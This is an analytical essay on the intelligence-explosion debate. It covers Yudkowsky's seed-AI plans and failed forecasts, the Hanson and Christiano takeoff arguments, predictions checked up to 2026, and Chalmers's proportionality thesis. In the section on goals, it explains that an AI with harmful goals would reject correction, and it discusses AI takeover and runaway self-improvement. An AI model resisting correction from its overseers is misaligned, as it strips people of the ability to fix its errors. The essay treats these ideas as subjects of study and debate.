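The main plan was to build the seed AI. He had once imagined the whole human race pooling its computers and expertise to do this, but he later wrote that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers.

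He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-equivalent intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, because he had decided that the brain needs so many neurons mainly to make up for their slowness, a limitation that fast chips don't have. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, this reduction means that sufficient hardware would be available fifteen to twenty years sooner. That would explain the whole move from 2025 to 2008 if the date had depended only on hardware.

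His third reason was that nanotechnology, and to a lesser extent cognitive science and commercial AI, had advanced faster than he expected. The fourth was a change in the question he was asking, which is not evidence about AI. He had stopped asking how absurd it was to expect a state pension and started asking how soon he had to do things if he wanted to do them before the Singularity. The new question draws attention to earlier dates.

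So the new date rested largely on an untested design. The next day Yudkowsky quoted another subscriber, Samantha Atkins, who had asked where he had written all this up, and where the development plans, funding and staff were.

In October 2001 Yudkowsky described his estimate as a probability curve, and in January 2002 Yudkowsky gave it again with a wider peak.

| Date of message | Most likely | Outer limits |
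|---|---|---|
| January 2001 | 2008 | Up to 2020 |
| October 2001 | 2008–2010 | Below 5% at 2005 and at 2020 |
| January 2002 | 2008–2015 | 2005–2020 |

A much-quoted version of the forecast, also from 2001, is "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It appears in Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a critical essay on Yudkowsky's predictions. Yudkowsky gave the same figures in his own words in the October message, on the conditions that there was no disaster such as a nuclear war and that there was a Singularity Institute to do the work. He later explained that he had got the outer dates by widening his real guess, 2008 to 2015, at both ends until anything outside the range seemed unlikely.

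Other people in the same circles were more cautious. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, a guide to the movement that wanted to hasten the Singularity, gave a range of 2005 to about 2030. Worley added that if the Singularity had not happened by 2030, a disaster had probably prevented it, which makes the forecast rather hard to refute. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) still kept to his 1993 window of 2005 to 2030.

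In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reviewed such predictions and found that experts and non-experts alike most often put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. The dates Yudkowsky favoured in 2001 were only seven to nine years away, which made his prediction bolder than usual but also meant it could soon be tested.

### What the missed dates count against

Yudkowsky's forecast was wrong. The Singularity Institute never built a seed AI, and 2020 passed without a superintelligence. Missing 2010 alone would have been ordinary bad luck, but 2020 was at the far edge of his forecast. He was also wrong about the deadline behind the plan. The project had been hurrying to finish before dangerous nanotechnology arrived, which he guessed in 1999 would happen by 2010, and it did not.

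Work on Flare did begin, and its 2001 documentation said that programmers would be able to use it to solve problems they could not realistically solve in any other language. Garfinkel judges that the Institute's technical work from those years has had little clear use in AI development.

This is strong evidence against the argument's claim that programmers can build the first program, at least if "programmers" means a few people with a cluster of computers and less than ten years. It is much weaker evidence about what happens after the threshold, because no program of Yudkowsky's got near it and so nobody learned whether improvement would have continued from there.

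Yudkowsky's confidence in both the date and the takeoff came from thinking through the same design, so if he misjudged how close that design was to working, his judgement of what it would do once it worked also deserves less trust. Garfinkel draws a similar lesson about Yudkowsky's later forecasts, though he admits that he deliberately picked bad predictions and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology prediction.

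The expectation that a small team would build self-improving AI has aged worst. In 2008 Yudkowsky still expected a few programmers with some deep insights to build an AI in a basement that could reprogram itself. The AI systems that write software today came from companies with vast amounts of data and computing power. In one respect this is closer to the strategy he dropped after July 2000, in which AI would earn money as a programming tool and an industry would grow around it.

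### Why the goals have to come first

A seed AI can rewrite any part of itself, including its goals. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky did not think programmers could prevent this. Lenat had stopped Eurisko from cheating by preventing it from modifying some of its code, but Yudkowsky rejected any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence, because it would fail as the AI improved. In his view, the AI has to be able to change its goals but not want to.

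His example was Gandhi, who was free to become evil but would not have chosen to, because he cared about people and an evil Gandhi would have hurt them. An AI likewise judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now, so an AI that cares about people will reject a change that would make it stop caring. But an AI that wants something harmful will also reject a correction, because the correction would leave it with less of what it wants.

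Errors in the AI's goals matter less before the threshold, because the AI still depends on its programmers and they can rewrite it. Past the threshold it no longer needs them, and they may soon be unable to overrule it. The goals therefore have to be right before the threshold, which means early, since nobody knows where the threshold is. Yudkowsky's rule was to allow "zero nonrecoverable errors" in the first version that goes on to surpass humans.

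The word "nonrecoverable" matters because he thought it nearly certain that the programmers would make mistakes about what is good. They had to build an AI that wanted to find and fix those mistakes, much as a decent person can change their mind about a moral question.

He knew he was assuming the worst. Someone planning a toll bridge, he wrote, should assume half the expected traffic when estimating revenue, but ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy trucks, when designing the structure. Similarly, a forecaster might reasonably expect slow improvement with human help, but someone choosing an AI's goals should prepare for a takeoff in weeks or hours. He thought the stakes justified this, because a 0.1% chance of an AI that affects six billion people matters as much as the certainty of one that affects six million.

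A low threshold makes the shortcut attractive but also makes this problem worse. If a very stupid program can start improving itself, it has to keep good goals throughout the process without being able to understand them. Yudkowsky admitted he was not sure that any programming or training could give lasting goals to a program below some level of intelligence.

The inference also depends on the AI being able to predict the effects of its own changes. Most of Eurisko's edits to its code introduced bugs, and a program like that could damage its goals by accident, however much it valued them. Yudkowsky responded by requiring goals robust enough to survive programming errors and faulty hardware. That requirement is sensible, but it is not a method for building such goals.

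### From building to warning

Yudkowsky originally aimed to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. He accepted only around the turn of the century that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He wrote *Creating Friendly AI* as a result, but in 2001 he still wanted to build a superintelligence soon. He thought waiting would only let computers get cheaper until noncompliant countries, then smaller groups, and finally a lone hacker could build one carelessly.

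Yudkowsky rejected regulation because he expected Congress to adopt unworkable rules, and he trusted that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called this neglect of politics a fundamental error. Yudkowsky was even more dismissive of the idea that humanity could simply agree not to develop AI, writing that anyone who thought so should first get the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons.

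The change was gradual, and in 2005 he was still looking for a very small number of brilliant programmers to build a seed AI. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, described the Institute's chief goal as making sure that whatever superhuman AI eventually appeared would be friendly, whoever built it.

Yudkowsky later disowned his early work, including the plan, the target dates and *Creating Friendly AI*, and told readers to treat anything from 2001 or before as the writing of a different person with the same name. But Garfinkel points out that Yudkowsky's retrospective essays are about why he took so long to see the danger of an AI with the wrong goals, and do not examine the failed forecasts.

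Yudkowsky later recalled putting the chance of catastrophe at around 50% in the early 2010s. By 2022 he was writing as if it were close to 100%. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. In 2001 he had called nearly the same policy impossible, objecting that somebody would not comply, and that is still the hardest objection to answer.

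He never gave up the threshold argument. He still expects AI to go far beyond human ability without needing its makers, and still thinks they get only one try. But he no longer believes anyone will get the goals right in time, so he now sees the third step of the argument, in which improvement continues without the programmers, as the threat rather than an advantage.

### Companies that now have the same aim

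Several well-funded companies now pursue what the Singularity Institute planned to do with two programmers. The most explicit about this aim is Recursive Superintelligence, whose founders include Richard Socher and Jeff Clune. GV, the venture capital firm that co-led its funding, sums up the idea in *Recursive Superintelligence* as "AI is code, and now AI can code." The company wants its systems to find their own limitations, write their own tests and rewrite their own code. Its first goal is a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs", which would start by working on AI. The company raised $650 million, more than two thousand times what Yudkowsky thought would keep his project running for three years.

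Clune told *Der Spiegel* in July 2026 that a self-improving AI had about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five, by mid-2031 (Schlak 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). He has an obvious interest in the answer, but his forecast is more careful than Yudkowsky's because it leaves an even chance that self-improving AI will take longer than five years.

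In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that the company might completely fail to meet them. If such a researcher helped to design the next model, and that model took over its job, AI would be improving through successive models built at the company rather than through a single program editing its own code.

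OpenAI has also advertised for a specialist in preventing risks from self-improving systems, at $295,000 to $445,000 a year. Anthropic has given no date. It wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet achieved recursive self-improvement, but that it could come before most institutions are prepared. When Zitong Yang spoke to Schlak, he had just finished a doctorate on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI. He was less sure that recursive self-improvement would come at all. He said that people still had to choose which part of the code the AI should improve, and that the AI still could not reliably tell whether its changes were any good.

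## Objections from diminishing returns and gradual progress

Robin Hanson raised most of the lasting objections to the threshold argument in a few messages to the Extropians mailing list in September 1998. He doubted that an AI's ability to rewrite its own code made it very different from other things that become more capable over time, such as students, companies and economies, none of which improve at a runaway pace.

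### Easy improvements come first

On 8 September Hanson asked why an isolated seed AI would find "a very long stream of easy big win improvements" in its own design. Smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, he wrote, but they make the easiest and most valuable improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder. Students, for example, get better at learning as they learn, but an extra year of school is eventually worth less than the one before, because teachers cover the most useful things early.

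Self-improvement can speed up or slow down, depending on whether the AI's research speed grows faster than the work each improvement takes. Suppose each improvement makes an AI 10% faster at research. If each improvement takes 5% more work than the last, the tenth takes about two-thirds as long as the first. If each takes 20% more work than the last, the tenth takes more than twice as long as the first.

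Yudkowsky replied the same day with his forecast of snaps and bottlenecks. He expected slow improvement only where people helped or added hardware. But an AI whose work grows by 20% each round keeps improving without human help, and each round takes longer than the last, so it neither snaps nor hits a bottleneck.

Neither man had measurements of how fast the difficulty rises. Economists later tried to estimate this for AI software, and the philosopher David Thorstad included the rising difficulty in a long critique of the intelligence explosion.

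### A few big insights or thousands of small ones

Hanson also thought that large, easy improvements are very rare and that growth comes mainly from many small ones, in AI programming as elsewhere. Yudkowsky saw AI's history as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". He named five of these wins, including neural networks and Lenat's Eurisko.

Hanson argued that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, someone could write them all on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since that is plainly false, much of what AI programmers know must consist of small things that take years to learn.

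Yudkowsky did write down his five insights, in about a sentence each. He argued that a short insight can still take years to understand, and gave the example of general relativity, which treats gravity as a curvature of space-time instead of a force. This is true, but physics students spend most of those years learning the many small pieces of mathematics and older physics they need to understand the insight. He also cited a new theory by the biologist H. Allen Orr, in which evolution adapts through a few major mutations and far more minor ones. That theory fits Hanson's view at least as well as Yudkowsky's.

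Neural networks proved to be the most important item on Yudkowsky's list. He summarised them as capturing a pattern in many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. Today's AI rests on this idea, so he was right to count it as a big win. But researchers already knew it in 1998, and they needed another two decades, far more data and computing power, and many smaller inventions to build general-purpose systems from it. A seed AI that had the same insight about its own design would presumably have needed most of those things too.

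### Jumps in growth rates

Hanson thought history contained sudden changes in how fast things grow, but no sudden changes in how large they are. If an economy of size 100 switches from growing at 3% a year to growing at 30%, it reaches 130 after one year and passes 1,000 after nine. A jump in size would take it from 100 to 1,000 almost at once. He thought farming and industry had brought changes in growth rate, and that they gave little support to what he called the "AI gods in a few weeks" scenarios.

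He has argued elsewhere that if another shift like those to farming and industry occurred, the world economy, which now doubles roughly every fifteen years, might start doubling every month or faster. But he rejects the idea that one AI could go from negligible to overwhelming while the rest of the world stays as it is.

### What would count as evidence

Yudkowsky's main answer was that no historical process contains the loop in which a mind redesigns itself. Hanson then tried to find out which comparisons Yudkowsky would accept, and on 17 September he listed ten candidates, including the growth of cities, scientific progress and the record of particular learning programs. He asked, if none of them applied, where the theory came from, whether anyone else used it, and what evidence could support it.

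Yudkowsky answered, "None, of course." He said he had designed a seed AI and so didn't need analogies, and he rejected them all, including those that favoured him. He had explained to the list a few days earlier that people can argue productively about how a specific AI would behave, but that a battle of analogies is basically unresolvable. He admitted that his theory was advanced enough to refute other people's forecasts but not to prove his own.

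That left Hanson's last question unanswered, because an unbuilt design is not evidence of how the system will behave. Yudkowsky was also less strict in practice, since he had supported his snaps and bottlenecks with analogies to the history of AI and of human evolution.

The next day Hanson complained that the claim was too vague to assess. Yudkowsky had put no numbers on "rapidly", "short time" or "self-sustaining". He had also predicted a mind with a billion times a human's power, but machines were already that much faster than people at arithmetic. Hanson suggested measuring intelligence by the income a thinker can earn from solving real problems.

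Ten years later Yudkowsky gave a more modest answer, which he called the "weak inside view". On this view, the past record is the best guide when a new case works like the old ones, as when a student guesses how long an essay will take. When the causes are new, people have to reason from those causes and should expect only rough predictions. This is sensible, but it also weakens his own forecasts, since a takeoff within weeks is a specific prediction.

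### One project against a trading economy

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools for improving tools. It plans to keep its improvements to itself until it is productive enough to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American computing pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, years before most people had heard of them. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation, in his collected debate with Yudkowsky, is that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of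 builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse helps a programmer edit text, but it does not make the programmer's brain better at inventing things. Both explanations fit what happened. If the loop was too weak, an AI that rewrites its own mind avoids the problem, but if Engelbart's team lacked insights that only a large community can supply, an AI working in isolation would lack them too.

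The two men agreed more closely about what lets one competitor leave the others behind. Hanson argued that a leader pulls away when quality depends on a few crucial choices and each win makes the next one easier, and that trade, shared standards and leaks of information hold it back. He thought farming and industry had spread fairly evenly because people could copy their neighbours, whereas the ancestors of all present life seem to have wiped out every rival. Yudkowsky accepted all these factors and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input, which he expected to be decisive for AI.

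Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether an AI's quality depends on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky expected a mind's architecture to matter most, and he doubted that AIs with different architectures could easily use each other's knowledge. A project with a better design could then get far ahead on its own. Hanson thought that most of a mind's ability lies in its content, meaning the many facts and skills it has accumulated. Content is slow to produce and can be bought, sold and copied, so he expected AI projects to trade it.

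If a project that makes 1% of the world's improvements to AI cuts itself off completely, it has to become about a hundred times as productive to keep pace with everyone else. A project that reads what others publish and hides its own results does better, since it gets all of the improvements while its rivals get 99% of them. But that lead is small, and the project has to make it large before its results leak. Hanson's argument is strong against a project that starts small, but much weaker against one that already makes most of the world's improvements, because that project has little to gain from trade.

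### One mind and the community that built it

A single human-level AI adds only one worker to the team that built it. If that team has a thousand researchers and they all stop working, the AI would need about a thousand years to make the progress they made in one. An AI would have to be far above human level to replace the whole team alone, so by this reasoning human-level AI is far below the self-improvement threshold.

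Anyone with enough computers can run a thousand copies of a program, which nobody can do with a good researcher. A thousand copies would match the group in numbers, and one copy running a thousand times as fast would do about as much thinking. The ability each copy needs then falls back to roughly human level, or perhaps lower if the copies are cheap. The threshold therefore depends on how much hardware the owner can afford as well as on how good the program is. If each copy needs $1 million worth of chips, a thousand cost $1 billion, which a large company could afford but a few programmers in a basement could not.

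A thousand copies of an AI are not quite equivalent to a community of a thousand people, who bring different training and habits. The copies have the same blind spots, so an idea that one would never think of may not occur to any of them. They also have to share the computers on which they test their ideas, and they don't replace the chip factories, power stations and suppliers that the group building an AI depends on. However, a useful skill that one copy learns may be easy to pass on to the rest.

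In *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), the transcript of a debate with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky imagined people giving a working artificial brain a hundred times as much hardware and running some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. He thought this would be substantially more brainpower than had gone into designing it. This is the best reply to the objection about communities, but the shortcut is partly lost because the project now needs vast amounts of hardware.

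### Existence, suddenness and the single project

Hanson and Yudkowsky called runaway self-improvement "foom", and people often ask whether someone believes in it as if that were one question. A critic can reject any of these claims while accepting the others:

| Claim | What happens if the critic is right |
|---|---|
| There is a self-improvement threshold within reach | AIs keep running out of improvements whenever people stop supplying new ideas |
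| AI will cross it suddenly | AI takes over research bit by bit, with large effects on the world beforehand |
| A single project will cross it alone | Many projects cross it at about the same time, copying and buying each other's improvements |

The four-step argument doesn't depend on how long anything takes or how many AIs are involved, so a critic can defeat it only by showing that there is no threshold. Diminishing returns could rule out a threshold, but only if improvements become so hard to find that a program stops improving or improves extremely slowly. Hanson's points about growth rates and trade are compatible with a threshold, but they count against Yudkowsky's default scenario, in which one AI gains power over the world before anyone can react.

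Reducing Suffering, a website of essays on ethics and the future, gives another reason to expect gradual change. It compares intelligence to an economy, in which many parts interact and a breakthrough in one improves the whole only a little. For example, if a component that does 10% of a mind's work became infinitely fast, the mind would speed up by only 11%. The argument is persuasive as long as no single change improves most of the parts at once. The dispute about chimpanzees and humans is largely about whether such changes exist.

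### Christiano's continuity argument

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes how Christiano inherited the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson. Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers. Machine learning advanced much faster than brain copying, and Alexander gives this as a reason why Hanson's position is now less relevant.

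In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the world. By the same argument, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it.

Companies would immediately use an AI that was only mediocre at AI research. At first it might make the research 10% faster, then 50%, then twice as fast. By the time an AI could continue the research without people, people and AIs together would already be making very rapid progress. People would matter less and less, so removing them entirely would give only a modest further boost. In 2021 Christiano added that if some system could take off in a day, an earlier system could have taken off in a month, and the takeoff would have started with the earlier system.

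He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, about six times the present rate, so even his slow takeoff would be unprecedented. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of his argument, notes that he expects much earlier and faster change than any mainstream view. In one of his examples, AI doubles the speed of AI research, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the pattern continued, the series would be over within a year of the first doubling, like the series of chip generations that Yudkowsky had proposed in 1996 and then abandoned.

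Yudkowsky answered with his nuclear pile analogy, in which multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to hugely different results. He granted that an AI mediocre at self-improvement would come before one that was good at it, perhaps by a month or possibly by an hour.

The simple model with a constant gain per round supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Below the threshold, each improvement that people make leads to further improvements by the AI, and with a gain of 0.99 the total improvement is a hundred times the original one. Progress therefore becomes spectacular before the threshold, as Christiano expects. But if this progress also raises the gain, the gain may rise from 0.9 to 1 very quickly, as Yudkowsky expects. How much warning people get depends on how long a round takes and how easily the gain rises, and we can't infer either from the analogy with neutrons.

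Christiano's case also depends on investors funding less powerful systems first. If someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, he argued, it was probably worth spending half as much six months earlier on one that could merely transform it. Yudkowsky thought this assumed that everybody knows which path leads to powerful AI. The Wright brothers' aircraft and the first nuclear pile were odd prototypes outside much larger industries, and he thought the decisive AI might be too. Christiano replied that such surprises happen in fields that have received little investment. He argued that Go programs improved so fast because a large laboratory took over from individual programmers, and that nobody could repeat such a jump in an industry that had already spent trillions.

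### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample to gradual progress is human evolution. He told Christiano that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have, but nowhere near 10% of the impact. They cannot drive cars even with ten times as many accidents as people, for example, or get 10% of the way to the Moon. Similarly, an AI slightly worse than another might be almost useless by comparison.

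Christiano answered that evolution selects for survival and reproduction, which chimpanzees are good at, and not for usefulness. A trait that isn't being selected for can change abruptly, as often happens with unimportant features of a technology. AI companies, however, do select for usefulness. If general reasoning makes an AI much more useful, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get some general reasoning early, and will then improve it step by step.

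A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture* argues that whether progress is continuous depends on the target of the optimisation, not on how clever the optimiser is. The commenter would expect continuous progress as long as engineers judged their AIs by usefulness, even if they were as blind as evolution.

Yudkowsky thought this missed the example's main lesson, which is that some small changes to a mind improve its performance in many areas at once. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it added a fairly small number of genes to an ape and produced a creature that could build nuclear reactors, a skill no ancestor had needed. An AI project could also come across such a change, and the jump in ability could happen even if the project had other goals.

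He is right that such changes are possible, and this also weakens the argument from many separate components. But humans with brains like ours spent tens of thousands of years as hunter-gatherers, building up knowledge, before they became powerful. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that brains improved continuously and that the leap came when humans became able to pass on what they learned, so that each generation no longer had to start again. An AI trained on a large share of everything people have written already has that advantage, so a similar leap would need some other cause.

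The human example is also only one case. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews arguments for a sudden jump, including this one, but finds that large jumps in technology are rare. Christiano's expectation of gradual progress is therefore the better default, though Yudkowsky's example is a real exception to it. The example would be stronger evidence for a sudden jump in AI if anyone could say in advance which changes to an AI resemble the step from ape to human.

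### The record up to 2026

Yudkowsky has claimed that events since 2008 refuted Hanson. He cited AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players; AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins; and GPT-3, a language model that could attempt a wide range of tasks. He said that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's view than his own was, and counted this as his own error. His claim is fair about generality. Hanson had taken seriously the idea of collecting knowledge by hand, but a single training method turned out to work across many fields.

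But none of these systems rewrote its own code. People made them by training larger networks on more data, so they are evidence about how far that method can go, not about self-improvement. They also learned mostly from human games, human writing or years of laboratory measurements, which is closer to Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content.

Christiano was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept claiming such victories in hindsight without having made forecasts. In 2021 he pressed Yudkowsky for forecasts, and a few of the resulting statements are definite enough to check.

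Christiano and Yudkowsky began with coding assistants. OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that wrote short programs, and Christiano thought it was not yet useful. He expected such tools to improve steadily and to speed up programming a great deal before AI became dangerous. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved so much within two that programmers everywhere adopted it. The tools did improve steadily, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. But Christiano's revenue estimates were far too low. He suggested that revenue might start below $10 million a year and double annually, which would give less than $160 million after four years. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that its coding assistant's revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year about six months after general release.

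Investment has also fit Christiano's prediction better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano expected companies to invest trillions of dollars in AI, largely in the hope of future profits, and to earn trillions from it as well. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. By 2025 the largest American technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year in total on data centres and equipment, largely for AI. At that rate, the total would pass a trillion dollars within a few years, although revenue from AI is still far behind.

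Yudkowsky did better on mathematics. He gave at least a 16% chance that by the end of 2025 an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano first put the chance below 4%, then settled on 8%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so the result is useful but modest evidence in his favour, by a factor of two or slightly more. Both systems solved five of the six problems and failed on the hardest. This fits another of Christiano's guesses, that an AI good enough for gold would probably not get everything right, because AI would progress through the range of human ability instead of skipping it.

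Christiano also thought that competition would soon force down Nvidia's high prices for AI chips, and that its shares would lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI. Nvidia instead became the most valuable company in the world. This suggests that one firm can stay well ahead even in an industry that many companies are trying to enter, which counts against the objection that no single project could pull far ahead. But the best AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close in ability in late 2026, and no laboratory has yet left the others behind by having its AI improve itself.

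Economic growth hasn't settled the matter either way. World output grew by about 3% in 2025, far below the 19% that Christiano's slow takeoff requires. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its trend until a superintelligence suddenly ended the world, and Christiano would also predict ordinary growth if the takeoff has not yet started. Their predictions differ only later, when the answer may come too late to be useful.

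In *AI Risk, Again*, a 2023 blog post, Hanson still thought that a local explosion would require several unlikely things to happen together, including a new method of self-improvement that works across an unusually wide range of tasks and doesn't soon run into diminishing returns.

Christiano expected AI to take over research gradually, but he never thought this made it safe. In *My views on "doom"*, a 2023 blog post, he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. Such a takeover could happen without a sudden jump or a single project far ahead of the others.

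## Restatements by Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

In 1998 Hanson asked why he could find no coherent, editorially reviewed analysis of the step beyond human-level AI. The best-known such analysis, *The Singularity* by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), appeared twelve years later in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers had first come across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. He numbered his premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong. Yudkowsky published his own version in 2013, and Bostrom published his in 2014. All three versions put less emphasis on a program editing its own source code than in 1998, and focus mainly on how much better a mind gets at designing minds as it becomes more intelligent.

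### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is his term for superintelligence, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
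3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he allowed for a far slower process than Yudkowsky expected. He also qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning that it holds only if nothing, such as a war or a ban, stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others.

Chalmers based the first premise mainly on the idea that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to copy in software. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

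The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, which is a way of making intelligent systems where people can easily improve the method to make more intelligent ones. Human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't give people more intelligent children. Copying a brain is not clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy is only more like the original. Machine learning is extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. This premise has held up well, as AI companies have repeatedly built more capable systems by extending the method that produced the last one.

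### Where the induction needs proportionality

Chalmers supported the third premise with a proof by induction. Suppose that people have an intelligence of 100 and build the first AI+, which has 110. Chalmers called the difference δ, so here δ is 10. He defined each later system as one created by its predecessor and more intelligent than it by at least δ. If every system creates another, their intelligence rises from 110 to at least 120, then at least 130, and so on, and eventually passes any level that counts as superintelligent.

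Most of Chalmers's argument is true by definition. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its creators because Chalmers picked it for that reason, and without defeaters, every system does what it can. The one substantive step is that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can build something significantly more intelligent than its creator could build. For this step, Chalmers relied on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

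In the example, the best system people can build has an intelligence of 110. This AI+ is 10 points more intelligent than they are, so if the thesis is true, the best system it can build has an intelligence of 120. If the thesis is false, the AI+ may still be a better designer than people but build nothing above 113, and the system it builds may build nothing above 114. In the terms of the 1998 model, the gain per round does not fall below 1 if the thesis is true.

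The difference is large if the increases are percentages. If each system is 10% more intelligent than its creator, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail, the increases are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and intelligence that starts at 100 never exceeds 122.

Chalmers needed the thesis to hold only for one kind of mind that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

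The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), which responds to 26 commentaries on the original paper, that his definition requires every increase to be at least δ, so the increases cannot shrink toward zero. That is correct, but a definition can't guarantee that anyone can build the next system. Chalmers accepted that this was the real issue, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis.

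Chalmers's own evidence for this claim is thin. He observed that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, raises two objections that both seem right. The first is that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. The second is that Chalmers treats intelligence and design ability as interchangeable, when many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to do what he did.

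A teacher in a Berkeley audience offered Chalmers a parody of the argument. If we could train a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, that person could train still better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers explained that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the human brain limits how far teaching can go. A defender of the intelligence explosion has to show that designing AI differs in these respects.

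### What became of the seed

Chalmers noted that the process could start well below human level, with a system able to improve itself or design better successors. This is Yudkowsky's seed AI, an idea to which Chalmers gave only a paragraph. He wrote that humanity is the clearest case of a system that can amplify intelligence, and that it isn't obvious that anything less intelligent could do it. His one theoretical example was the Gödel machine, a self-improving program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed but nobody had implemented.

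Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that does not rely on general intelligence. An explosion only needs some ability that helps its owner create systems with more of the same ability, and programming may be one. If people can write a program that programs better than they do, and better programmers can write better programmers in turn, programming ability will explode. Other abilities, such as doing science, will grow too if they rise with programming ability or with the ability to create good scientists. This version suits a seed AI that is especially good at programming better than his main argument does, though the first program still has to outdo the people who wrote it at programming.

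Chalmers therefore counted a lack of such connections as a separate obstacle. He thought diminishing returns were the most serious obstacle to the growth itself. He considered two others unlikely: that human intelligence is close to the upper limit, and that people are unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves.

He thought it more likely that someone would choose to stop. People might ban the research, or an AI+ might decide that creating a successor was not in its interest. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that their government would not impose one, because a foreign power might then build AI+ first.

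### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) leaves such choices out. He wanted to know how fast an AI could improve if it tried as hard as it could and nobody stopped it. He had noticed that people could avoid the subject by switching between two answers. They would say that regulation would prevent an explosion, and if someone doubted that, they would say that an explosion was impossible anyway.

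On his account, this depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment. A mind can use its thinking to get better algorithms, faster computers or more computers, which let it do more or better thinking, but how much more or better is unknown.

He also widened the definition of self-improvement to include an AI writing a successor, building a better chip factory or earning money to rent servers. Self-improvement could also involve a whole population of AIs, so the threshold can apply to a company full of AIs as well as to a single program.

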